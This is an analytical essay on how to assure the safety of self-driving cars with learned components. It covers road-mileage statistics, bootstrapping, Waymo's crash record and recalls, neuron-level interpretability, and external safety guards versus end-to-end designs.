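Testing and road mileage usually cannot show that a learned component is safe. Nobody can honestly be 95% confident that a pedestrian detector never misses a pedestrian, so road-testing research now starts from a weaker assumption. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) allows for systems that sometimes fail and requires only a partial belief from the assessor, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The method then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that belief.

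Suppose a developer is 90% confident, before any driving, that its car kills at no more than a tenth of the human rate. In the least favourable case, the car kills at exactly a tenth of the human rate if the developer is right and just above the human rate if it is wrong. About 75 million miles without a death would then give 95% confidence that the car is safer than human drivers, compared with 272 million under the original formula. If the developer began with only 50% confidence, it would need 297 million miles, more than the original formula requires. A developer therefore gains from this method only if it has good evidence from sources other than road driving.

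### Bootstrapping

Bootstrapping lets a developer justify a system's deployment in stages, rather than for its whole working life at the start. The developer deploys a few copies, waits for them to build up a clean record, and uses this record to justify a larger deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) credits Bishop and colleagues with a formal version for autonomous vehicles, in which each stage needs a conservative estimate that the fleet will complete it without a failure.

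Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which a small fleet will run for 100,000 hours in its first year. With justified prior confidence and the tenfold multiplier, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to justify that year. If it passes without a failure, its 100,000 hours can justify about a million in the second year. Five such tenfold steps lead from 10,000 hours of testing to a billion hours of operation.

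According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping when it relies only on tests and accumulating experience, but accepts it when it starts from justified confidence. In the example, 10,000 clean hours without that initial confidence would give only a 9% chance of a clean first year.

Koopman also objects that early users bear more risk. In the example, the worst-case chance of a failure is about 4% in every stage, but the first stage covers 100,000 hours and the fifth covers a billion. The estimated risk per hour is therefore 10,000 times higher at the start. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this but consider the practice ethically sound, because the risk at each stage is tolerable and later experience reduces the estimate.

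This is a good reply if the first-year risk is tolerable. If the software stays the same, early users face the same danger as later ones, and only the evidence improves. But early users produce evidence that mostly benefits later users, and so do the pedestrians around them, who did not volunteer. A developer could reduce this burden by growing more slowly. If each stage only matched the failure-free hours already completed, instead of multiplying them by ten, the worst-case chance of a failure in a stage would fall from about 4% to just over 1%.

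Bootstrapping also assumes that there are no failures. In commercial aviation, operators report incidents promptly, investigators look for causes, and regulators can order repairs or ground a fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating after a fault is found and some repairs are imperfect. Repairing a learned component often means retraining it, which may change behaviour tested in earlier driving.

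### What the robotaxi record shows

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes on non-freeway roads with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same counties. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and it counts every crash that involves one of its cars, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
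|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row depends on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply three that caused a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. A count of three is consistent with a true average of 0.6 to 8.8, so the real reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is a large improvement even at the low end.

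The methods come from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's own researchers. The most recent study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. Insurance claims provide a separate check. Waymo cites a peer-reviewed study, led by the insurer Swiss Re, that covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers and no bodily injury claims.

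The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines*, in July 2026 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. Many describe trivial contacts that no ordinary driver would report, so they read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They included doubtful cases in the robotaxis' crash count.

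This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers had about 900,000 police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

Those totals combine results that differ widely in certainty. Waymo's cars drove into the back of another vehicle only twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers, and the interval excludes chance as an explanation. Three crashes with cyclists gave a rate 19% above the human one, but the interval ran from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's newer figures, from more than five times the distance, show nine injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had 65. Similarly, the IIHS study found Waymo's crash rate in Austin 3% higher than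 that of human drivers, based on two crashes in about half a million miles. After 21 million miles in the city, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes.

### Why deaths remain unsettled

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. At the human rate in their data, the expected number over that distance is about 1.1, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes.

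Waymo's 271.3 million miles are, by coincidence, almost exactly the distance the formula gives for the 2025 national death rate. But federal crash reports from June 2025 to May 2026 include one death, according to a Tucson news report, *Data*. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025 and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off. The software may have had little to do with this death, but leaving it out would bias the comparison, because the human figures also include deaths in crashes where the driver was not at fault.

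The choice of human baseline matters too. At the national rate, there would be about three deaths over Waymo's distance. At the rate in the IIHS data, which count every vehicle in a fatal crash, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the same distance. One fatal crash against an expected six would be statistically significant, but two would not. The figure of six is rough because the data cover whole urban areas, including roads much faster than those where Waymo does most of its driving. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

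Other evidence suggests that deaths will fall as well. Serious injuries are much rarer, and the software does not speed and cannot be drunk. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But crashes with injuries and crashes with deaths can have different causes, and a simulation tests only the situations that somebody put into it. The mileage is therefore enough to establish that Waymo's cars reduce injuries on the streets where they drive, and it shows fairly convincingly that they reduce serious injuries there. It is not yet enough to establish that they reduce deaths, and it is nowhere near enough to show that they are a hundred times safer than people. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that target plausible given how the public reacts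 to deaths that machines cause.

### Fleets with weaker records

Waymo's results are weak evidence of how safe other companies' cars are. Cruise, one of whose cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police, 38 of them in 2023. About 35% of all the incidents it reported met that standard, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise's cars were also somewhat more likely than Waymo's to be the main contributor to a crash.

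Teoh and colleagues compared crash rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily, and could not calculate a rate for Cruise. Of Cruise's 41 crashes, 32 were in San Francisco, where human drivers had 2.4 police-reported crashes per million miles. To match that rate with 32 crashes, Cruise would have needed about 13 million driverless miles in the city.

Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, which gives no figures. A small fleet's early crash rate can be very misleading, as Waymo's start in the city showed. Still, the burden of proof is on the company that wants to put the cars on the road, and it can't show that they are safe if they have driven too few miles to give a reliable crash rate.

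### When the software or the roads change

The formula assumes one system with one failure rate. Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many software and hardware releases, which the company pools because dividing them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety so far, but much less so for judging the latest release. If a release covered 15 million miles without a serious-injury crash before it was replaced, that would be just enough to show that it has fewer such crashes than human drivers, but far too few miles to show anything about deaths.

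Miles driven on old software are still some evidence that a new release is safe, if there is good reason to think the new release is no worse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that applies evidence from before a software change to the changed software, assuming the change is an improvement. The developer then has to justify that assumption, and cannot do so with the old miles.

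Waymo has the best published safety record, but it does not treat that record as proof that a release is safe enough. It says that it decides this before release, using a set of tests and a safety case, and then uses the crash data to check whether the process worked.

A change of roads raises the same problem. Waymo's comparison doesn't cover freeways or cities with much snow, and the company paused its freeway service in May 2026 because of difficulties around construction sites. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much evidence from an old setting can add to confidence in a system in a new one. In its example, an assessor starts with 80% confidence in the system and believes the new setting is probably no harder than the old. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, confidence is 84%. Adding 1,000 from the old setting raises it to only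 about 90%, and it then levels off.

The formula also treats failures as independent, but cars running the same software can fail together. Engadget reported that a malfunction in Wuhan, China, stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road. Millions of uneventful miles are weak evidence of how a whole fleet will behave when it meets the same unfamiliar problem at once.

### Fair baselines and complete reports

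The figures for human drivers include people who were drunk, tired or distracted. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) limits its conclusion accordingly, with the institute's president calling the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober drivers but says nobody knows how many miles sober drivers drive. The nearest substitute is insurance data covering 25 million miles, in which Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of recent car models and 92% fewer than all drivers.

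Robotaxis also drive empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes happened with nobody in the car, so fewer people could be hurt. This explains some of the fall in injuries but probably not most of it. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as crashes with injuries.

Reporting gaps affect both the human and the Waymo figures. NHTSA estimates that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so human underreporting probably makes it look slightly worse on those measures. However, Waymo lists a possible serious injury as unknown until it obtains the police report, so its count of three could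 rise.

The comparison leaves out some harm because the driverless figures exclude injuries that happen with somebody in the driver's seat. Engadget cites a TechCrunch investigation which found that Waymo and Zoox test cars injured dozens of the companies' own test drivers in 2025, often by braking suddenly for debris that was not there.

American companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not how far their cars have driven, and they can black out parts of each crash description. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require monthly mileage for each location, recorded separately for supervised and driverless cars. Outsiders could then calculate a crash rate for every fleet, provided the companies report their crashes fully. Cruise did not fully report the crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

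## Why learned behaviour is hard to specify and understand

Developers cannot establish from road mileage how often a car will kill someone, so they need other grounds for confidence in its safety. With conventional software, engineers get many of these from a specification, a written statement of what the program must do, and from reading the code to check that it complies. A learned component often has no complete specification, and engineers can learn little from reading its millions of numbers.

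### The semantic gap

The semantic gap arises because designers' intentions are partly unspoken and often vague, while a specification has to be explicit. For example, an engineer has to turn the intention "take care around school buses" into requirements about flashing lights, distances, speeds and the stop arm (a sign that swings out from the side of an American school bus), and will probably leave something out.

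Burton and colleagues trace the gap to three causes. The first is an open environment. Buses stop at junctions and on side streets, in all kinds of weather, and no list of such situations will be complete. The second is the complexity of the system itself, whose sensors and programs interact in ways that are hard to predict. The third is the transfer of decisions from people to the machine. Nobody had to write down how a human driver judges that a bus has finished unloading. But a robotaxi has no driver to fall back on, so its specification must cover every situation, including those in which no completely safe action is available.

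Machine learning only postpones the problem of specifying behaviour, because the developer must still show that the learned behaviour matches the intention. Burton and colleagues call this a "no free lunch" effect. Suppose a network has learned from thousands of recordings of cars waiting for school buses. In a test, a bus keeps its lights flashing after the last child has gone, and its driver waves the car on. The developer can't mark the test as passed or failed without having decided what the car should do.

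Most people recognise a dangerous pass when they see one, so judging a recording is easier than writing a specification. But those judgements give no assurance about situations that nobody has looked at.

### Specification, generalisation, robustness and opacity

People often say that a car "failed to understand" a situation, but this can describe several different problems.

A specification may be incomplete. In May 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic by hand, and passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the way ahead cleared, the car drove off without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. A requirement to obey an officer's signal is incomplete if it omits how long the signal stays in force. Waymo has not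 published its requirements, so they may have been complete and the software at fault.

Generalisation can fail even when the requirement is clear. California's highway patrol sometimes slows traffic with a rolling roadblock, in which a police car with flashing lights zigzags across all the lanes. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that a Waymo tried to drive past one. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, it briefly used the shoulder before police blocked it. A rule against overtaking roadblocks would not have helped if the software misclassified this one as a slow car.

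A network lacks robustness if a tiny change in its input greatly changes its output, as in Burton and colleagues' example, where a network recognised a pedestrian in one video frame but classified it as probably a road sign in the next. To see how this can happen, suppose a detector multiplies each of a million pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight averaging 0.001 in size, and adds the results. Shifting every pixel by 0.005 in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.005 = 5. With the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, this shift, which nobody looking at the picture would notice, can lower the probability assigned to a pedestrian from 92% to 8%. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, so a test with random noise can miss the weakness. Real networks do more than add, but small changes can build up in them too.

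Opacity means people cannot tell why a system produced a particular output. When NHTSA investigated Waymo's cars for passing stopped school buses, it asked the company to explain the decisions behind each pass. It requested video, planned paths and predicted movements, plus further views of the software's perception and planning wherever these materials did not fully explain the driving (NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025)). Opacity makes the other weaknesses harder to find and repair, though it does not cause a crash by itself.

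### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and children were getting off. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near the children and continued down its left side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar earlier incidents were highly likely (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)).

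There were many incidents in Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on its buses. In November the district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman quotes the district's police chief as saying that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment".

Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which is Waymo's filing, attributes the cars' passing of stopped school buses to two parts of the software that worked badly together. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a bus as blocking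 that bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car on to clear the road. Moving on would have been sensible in other circumstances, but the software did not give staying still a high enough priority.

Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October and installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

This explanation probably does not cover every pass. The August release reached most of the fleet only in mid-September, but the district has videos of passes from as early as the first week of classes in August, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Waymo's engineers also found the fault while investigating an increase in the rate of passes, which implies that some had happened before the increase.

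By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo vehicles, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. At least four came after the November update that was meant to correct the problem (CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

In one of these, the immediate mistake was human. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children on East Oltorf Street. It sent a question to the remote staff who advise the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved (NTSB, *Automated Driving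 System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026).

In this case the software behaved correctly until a remote worker gave it wrong information. But engineers had decided that one remote answer would be enough to let the car proceed, even with the bus's signals in view of its cameras. Remote staff may also have contributed to other cases in which cars passed buses. NHTSA asked Waymo about their role in December 2025, and the NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause.

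In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the correction failed, and the total number of incidents is confidential, as the blog Bot Mutiny notes in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

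Waymo also says that its cars behave better around school buses than people do. It may be right, since human drivers in Austin were illegally passing stopped school buses more than 10,000 times a year. To check the claim, outsiders would need to know how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each meet a stopped bus, and NHTSA has asked Waymo for its figure. Even if Waymo is right, assurance would still be a problem, because its cars continued to pass stopped buses after the company had installed and validated a correction.

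### Floods, closed lanes and the learned components

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at risk of flooding, according to its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This narrows the operating domain, which Burton and colleagues recognise as a way to reduce the semantic gap, though it also limits the service. It does not change how the software responds to a flooded road, and in May Waymo was still developing a final remedy.

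Construction zones proved harder. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned works. On 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, attributes the errors to the cars wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. Waymo updated the software in June and returned to the freeways. Between 1 October and 6 November, its cars entered closed lanes eight more times. Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November, but three more cars did the same on 9 November. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway service nationwide.

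The table shows where each fault falls in the car's loop of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. It includes an earlier recall over thin barriers, which NBC Washington describes in *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*.

| Recall | Vehicles | What went wrong | Where the fault seems to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates, 2025 | 1,212 | Software sometimes missed thin barriers | Understanding |
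| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars moved off to avoid being in the way | Prediction and priorities |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Software detected water, but cars drove on | Deciding |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars missed the zone or put other hazards first | Understanding, deciding or both |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed lanes and kept driving | Apparently understanding |
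| Officers' hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars could ignore a signal once the officer was hidden | Keeping track of the scene |

The available accounts of these recalls do not establish that a learned component was at fault. Waymo uses learned models to recognise objects and to predict what other road users will do, so the change of 20 August probably involved one. But the new predictions may have been more accurate overall, and the fault may have been in a hand-written priority that relied on them. The flood case could equally have come from a badly chosen threshold in ordinary code. The recalls do demonstrate the semantic gap, which conventional software also has. Learning makes it worse when nobody can tell from examining the network what it will do in an unfamiliar case.

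### Does confidence require understanding?

Bloomfield and Rushby argue against relying on learning alone, on the premise that justified confidence in a critical system requires understanding how it works. Test results show what the system did in the situations engineers tried. On this view, engineers need to know what produced those results before they can expect the same elsewhere. For example, one classifier relied on snow to identify wolves. It could score well on similar photographs, but only somebody who knew about the snow could predict its mistakes on others.

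In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, rejects a requirement that medical AI be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. They still cannot fully explain how lithium steadies mood, yet few people would think it wrong to give it to a patient it helps. London argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, explaining a result can matter less than being able to produce and verify it.

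Explanations can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that this would prevent sudden deaths. A randomised trial found that patients on two of the drugs were more likely to die than those on a placebo. An engineer with a plausible explanation of what a network is doing could be just as wrong, and would be better off with a good test.

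London is right that understanding is not always necessary, but the comparison with medicine works less well for cars. Doctors can apply a trial's results to later patients because the drug stays the same and human bodies change slowly. A robotaxi company repeatedly replaces its software, and a change to one part can alter behaviour elsewhere, as Waymo's new prediction method did around school buses. Roads change too, sometimes overnight when a construction crew puts out cones.

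The harms also differ in frequency. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a serious reaction, doctors can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000. That risk may be acceptable to someone already ill. Road deaths are far too rare for a company to test for them again with each release.

A defender of London might compare robotaxis to drugs, but the comparison is weak. Rare side effects of drugs also emerge only after approval, and regulators accept this and keep watching. However, a patient can usually refuse a drug or stop taking it, while pedestrians usually can't opt out of the risk from robotaxis. One patient's bad reaction also doesn't mean that thousands of others are about to have it, whereas a failure in one robotaxi can recur across a fleet running the same software.

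The premise is therefore too broad. A developer can be justifiably confident about fairly common outcomes in stable conditions without knowing how the network works. For rare deaths, new software and changed roads, the developer needs both good results and an understanding of something that limits what the car can do, which might be the network or a simpler mechanism around it.

### What single neurons can reveal

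Researchers have recently become more hopeful about understanding the network itself. Many have thought that most of its neurons, or small computing units, respond to a mix of unrelated concepts. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported that one neuron in an image classifier responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. They also traced how the same network recognised a car by detecting windows above wheels, so networks that process images can be at least partly understood.

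Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that individual neurons are mostly understandable after all. He estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if researchers consider positive and negative activations separately. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, November 2026).

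These results weaken the claim that nobody can understand a neural network, but they leave much unproved about a car's perception. A language model processes text, while a robotaxi's networks combine camera images with lidar and radar. Even if the 90% figure carried over, a decision to brake might depend on 50 neurons, some of them unclear. If the unclear neurons were scattered at random, the chance that all 50 were clear would be 0.9^50, or about half a percent.

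Knowing each neuron's main function also does not show how the neurons work together. A neuron that responds to pedestrians in every image a researcher has examined may not respond to one in an unfamiliar costume, and such cases matter for safety. Proving how a network behaves across a range of inputs is a separate task. The evidence would be more persuasive if researchers examined a pedestrian detector's neurons, predicted a kind of person it would miss, and then confirmed the prediction in tests.

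## Whether to trust the learned component or limit it from outside

Nobody yet understands a neural network well enough to predict all its dangerous mistakes, but a developer can add an external safeguard to limit the damage. The argument that companies owe the public this protection has five premises.

1. A company may deploy an autonomous system in a safety-critical role only if it has good grounds for believing that the system will cause serious harm no more often than a very low rate.
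2. Training and test results alone cannot supply those grounds before deployment, because harm at that rate is too rare to show up in any feasible amount of testing.
3. Nobody understands learned components well enough for that understanding to make up the difference.
4. Checks and limits from outside the component can make up the difference.
5. Nothing else that is available can.

A company that deploys a learned component in such a role therefore owes complementary assurance.

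The first premise does not cover every use of AI. Bloomfield and Rushby call assurance strong for failure rates of about one in a billion, modest for one in a million and weak for one in a thousand, and they accept that many applications do not need strong assurance. Testing alone might support a bound of one in a thousand, which might be enough for a system that suggests acne creams but would not be enough for cars. Even if a robotaxi need only match human drivers, the second premise still applies because of the mileage needed to show that it does.

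Arithmetic shows how the fourth premise could be true. Suppose a developer wants to show that its car kills someone at most once in 10 million hours, a little over a third of the human rate at 25 miles an hour. Testing the whole car would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. The developer could instead show that the learned planner proposes a deadly path at most once in 10,000 hours, and that a separate checker misses at most one such path in 1,000. Testing the planner would take 30,000 hours without a deadly proposal, and testing the checker would take about 3,000 staged deadly paths without a miss.

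But the staged paths have to resemble the planner's real mistakes. If half of those mistakes involve pedestrians that neither the planner nor the checker has detected, the checker will miss half of the deadly paths, and the developer can claim no better than one death in 20,000 hours.

### Safe AI and safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways of justifying confidence in a system with learned parts. Engineers who take the dependability perspective assume that the learned part may fail and base the case for safety on simpler components that guard against its failures. Those who take the trustworthiness perspective seek assurance for the learned part itself, through careful training, fine tuning, built-in restrictions and automated examination. The two perspectives differ in how much the safety argument relies on the learned part. A pure dependability argument does not rely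 on it at all, so the argument must hold even if the network's output is nonsense, while a pure trustworthiness argument relies on it fully.

The practice of guarding a component that nobody fully understands predates modern machine learning. Engineers used very similar methods to put off-the-shelf software "of uncertain pedigree" into critical systems.

Bloomfield and Rushby favor "safe use of AI" over "safe AI", a contrast they take from Winther and Fredriksen. For Utah's acne prescriber, training the AI until it rarely picks the wrong treatment would be an attempt at safe AI, while limiting it to a short list of permitted creams is safe use. The more of a system is AI, the more its developers tend to depend on making the AI trustworthy, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, who think this rarely provides credible assurance.

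They nevertheless place real systems on a spectrum between the two perspectives, mainly because of perception. A drone confined to a fixed block of airspace can have a guard with no AI in it, since conventional navigation can locate the drone and conventional guidance can turn it back. A car's guard has to locate pedestrians, which usually takes machine learning. The safety argument must then rely partly on the guard's own learned perception. Simple emergency braking can avoid that reliance, but it deals mainly with collisions ahead and intervenes abruptly. Engineers can sometimes move a system along the spectrum by giving it a closed track, as on the Docklands railway.

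Taking the trustworthiness perspective does not mean relying on learning alone. An engineer who studies a network's neurons, or proves that its output stays within set limits, is doing complementary assurance. She may reject the third premise and see no need for a guard, but she agrees that good test results are not enough.

A guard also has a semantic gap, because it enforces only the requirements that somebody wrote. If nobody thought of flooded roads, for example, even a correctly built guard will not stop the car from driving into the water. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. The accidents came from inadequate requirements, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose manufacturer had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

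### The case for a single network

In end-to-end learning, one neural network turns sensor data into steering and acceleration, with no hand-written stages in between. According to Axios, Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building such systems. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, gave the company's reasons for this approach in a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025).

His first reason is that rules are a poor way to express what people want. One Tesla avoided a puddle by driving in the oncoming lane, which was clear. A programmer writing rules for this behaviour would have to weigh the unpleasantness of driving through a puddle against the risk of crossing into the other lane, and the right balance changes with the scene. Another Tesla waited for the last of several chickens to cross the road, although there was no risk of a collision. A network can learn such preferences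 from human driving.

Elluswamy also thinks the interface between perception and planning loses information. If perception software gives a 60% probability that a shape beside a parked van is a child, but can report only "child" or "no child", the planner will either brake hard for what may be a shadow or ignore what may be a child. A single network can use that probability in planning and slow the car a little. It also runs in a predictable time, while conventional code with many branches may not.

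To handle rare cases, he says, Tesla searches what he estimates to be 500 years of driving for unusual events and trains on those. In one of his clips, a car ahead begins to spin, and the Tesla brakes at roughly 4 metres per second squared before that car hits the barrier and bounces back into its lane. Few engineers would have written a rule for that, but one clip chosen by the company cannot show how often its cars miss such a danger.

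In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues that combining a rule-based system with a learned one often gives "the worst of both worlds" or just adds cost and complexity. A rule-based guard that brakes for harmless objects, for instance, would make the learned driver less smooth and still miss dangers that its rules left out. Kendall thinks engineers now have good tools for understanding networks, but he considers it naive to expect that they could trace a complex intelligent machine's behaviour to a single line of code.

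These are good reasons to learn driving from data, but they are weaker arguments against adding a guard, which only has to rule out dangerous actions and can leave the driver to choose well among the many acceptable ones. If the car needs four seconds in the oncoming lane at 10 metres a second, and oncoming traffic may be doing 15, the gap closes at 25 metres a second. The guard can allow the manoeuvre whenever there is 100 metres of clear road plus a margin, without anyone having to specify how much avoiding a puddle matters. The guard still has to detect whether the road is clear.

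Both men concede points that support the second premise. Elluswamy calls evaluation the hardest of the problems he describes, because a network can do very well on recorded drives and then drive badly. He also warns that the network may learn spurious correlations, since it must reduce its input to two numbers, and thirty seconds of input can amount to two billion units of data. Kendall says developers need an architecture that is safe by design and a robust safety case, and cannot simply add data and hope hallucinations disappear. He rejects one kind of outside check but accepts that a company must provide more than training and test results.

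### Four designs

Waymo's system has more in common with Tesla's than their public disagreement suggests. Waymo used to have separate modules for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and tracking cars, an arrangement it now calls "modular spaghetti". The stages of its current model exchange learned numerical codes, and engineers train them together, so training can use a mistake in the final output to correct every stage. This design answers much of Elluswamy's complaint about lost information.

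The same model also produces explicit objects and road features, which can be used to check its plans while the car is driving. The separate checking layer compares each proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks paths that risk a collision. Waymo calls this layer independent, but also says that the decoder that generates the paths produces signals for validating them. If the checking layer relies on those signals, it may miss a pedestrian whom the decoder has missed. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that nobody can assure a guard that uses the same unassured picture of the surroundings as the planner.

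Tesla's network can produce a three-dimensional map of occupied space, a list of traffic signs or an explanation in words. Engineers use these outputs to find faults, but Elluswamy says only the control actions matter in the car, and he describes no separate checker. Tesla relies heavily on a learned simulator, where engineers can replay an old failure, such as a car passing too close to a pedestrian, to see whether the latest network does better. They can also add a vehicle that cuts across the road. This is still testing, however realistic the simulation is. One network generates the video and another drives through it, so a hazard missing from the data behind both may never come up. By early 2026, Elluswamy was saying Tesla's robotaxis in Austin ran without a safety driver.

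The chipmaker NVIDIA combines the two approaches in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end network does the main driving while a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel to provide redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. The second stack may therefore catch some objects that the network misses. As described, this design is closer to the dependability perspective than Waymo's.

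How well a classical driving stack limits a learned one depends on which prevails when they disagree and how often the classical stack is wrong. NVIDIA explained neither when it announced the Mercedes-Benz CLA's software in January 2026. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, and this evaluator may choose between the two stacks. The CLA's system is Level 2, which requires a driver to supervise it, so a good safety record would partly reflect the drivers.

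Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, takes a fourth approach. It relies on what it calls invariants, which are clear traffic rules that every driver must obey. Aurora's *AI Alignment* describes software that proposes many possible behaviours and then ranks them, so a rule can remove a dangerous behaviour without specifying the best one. Aurora predicted in 2024 that any system described as end-to-end would turn out not to be end-to-end in practice. NVIDIA's second stack fits the prediction, but Tesla's account of its own system does not.

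### Which disagreements evidence could settle

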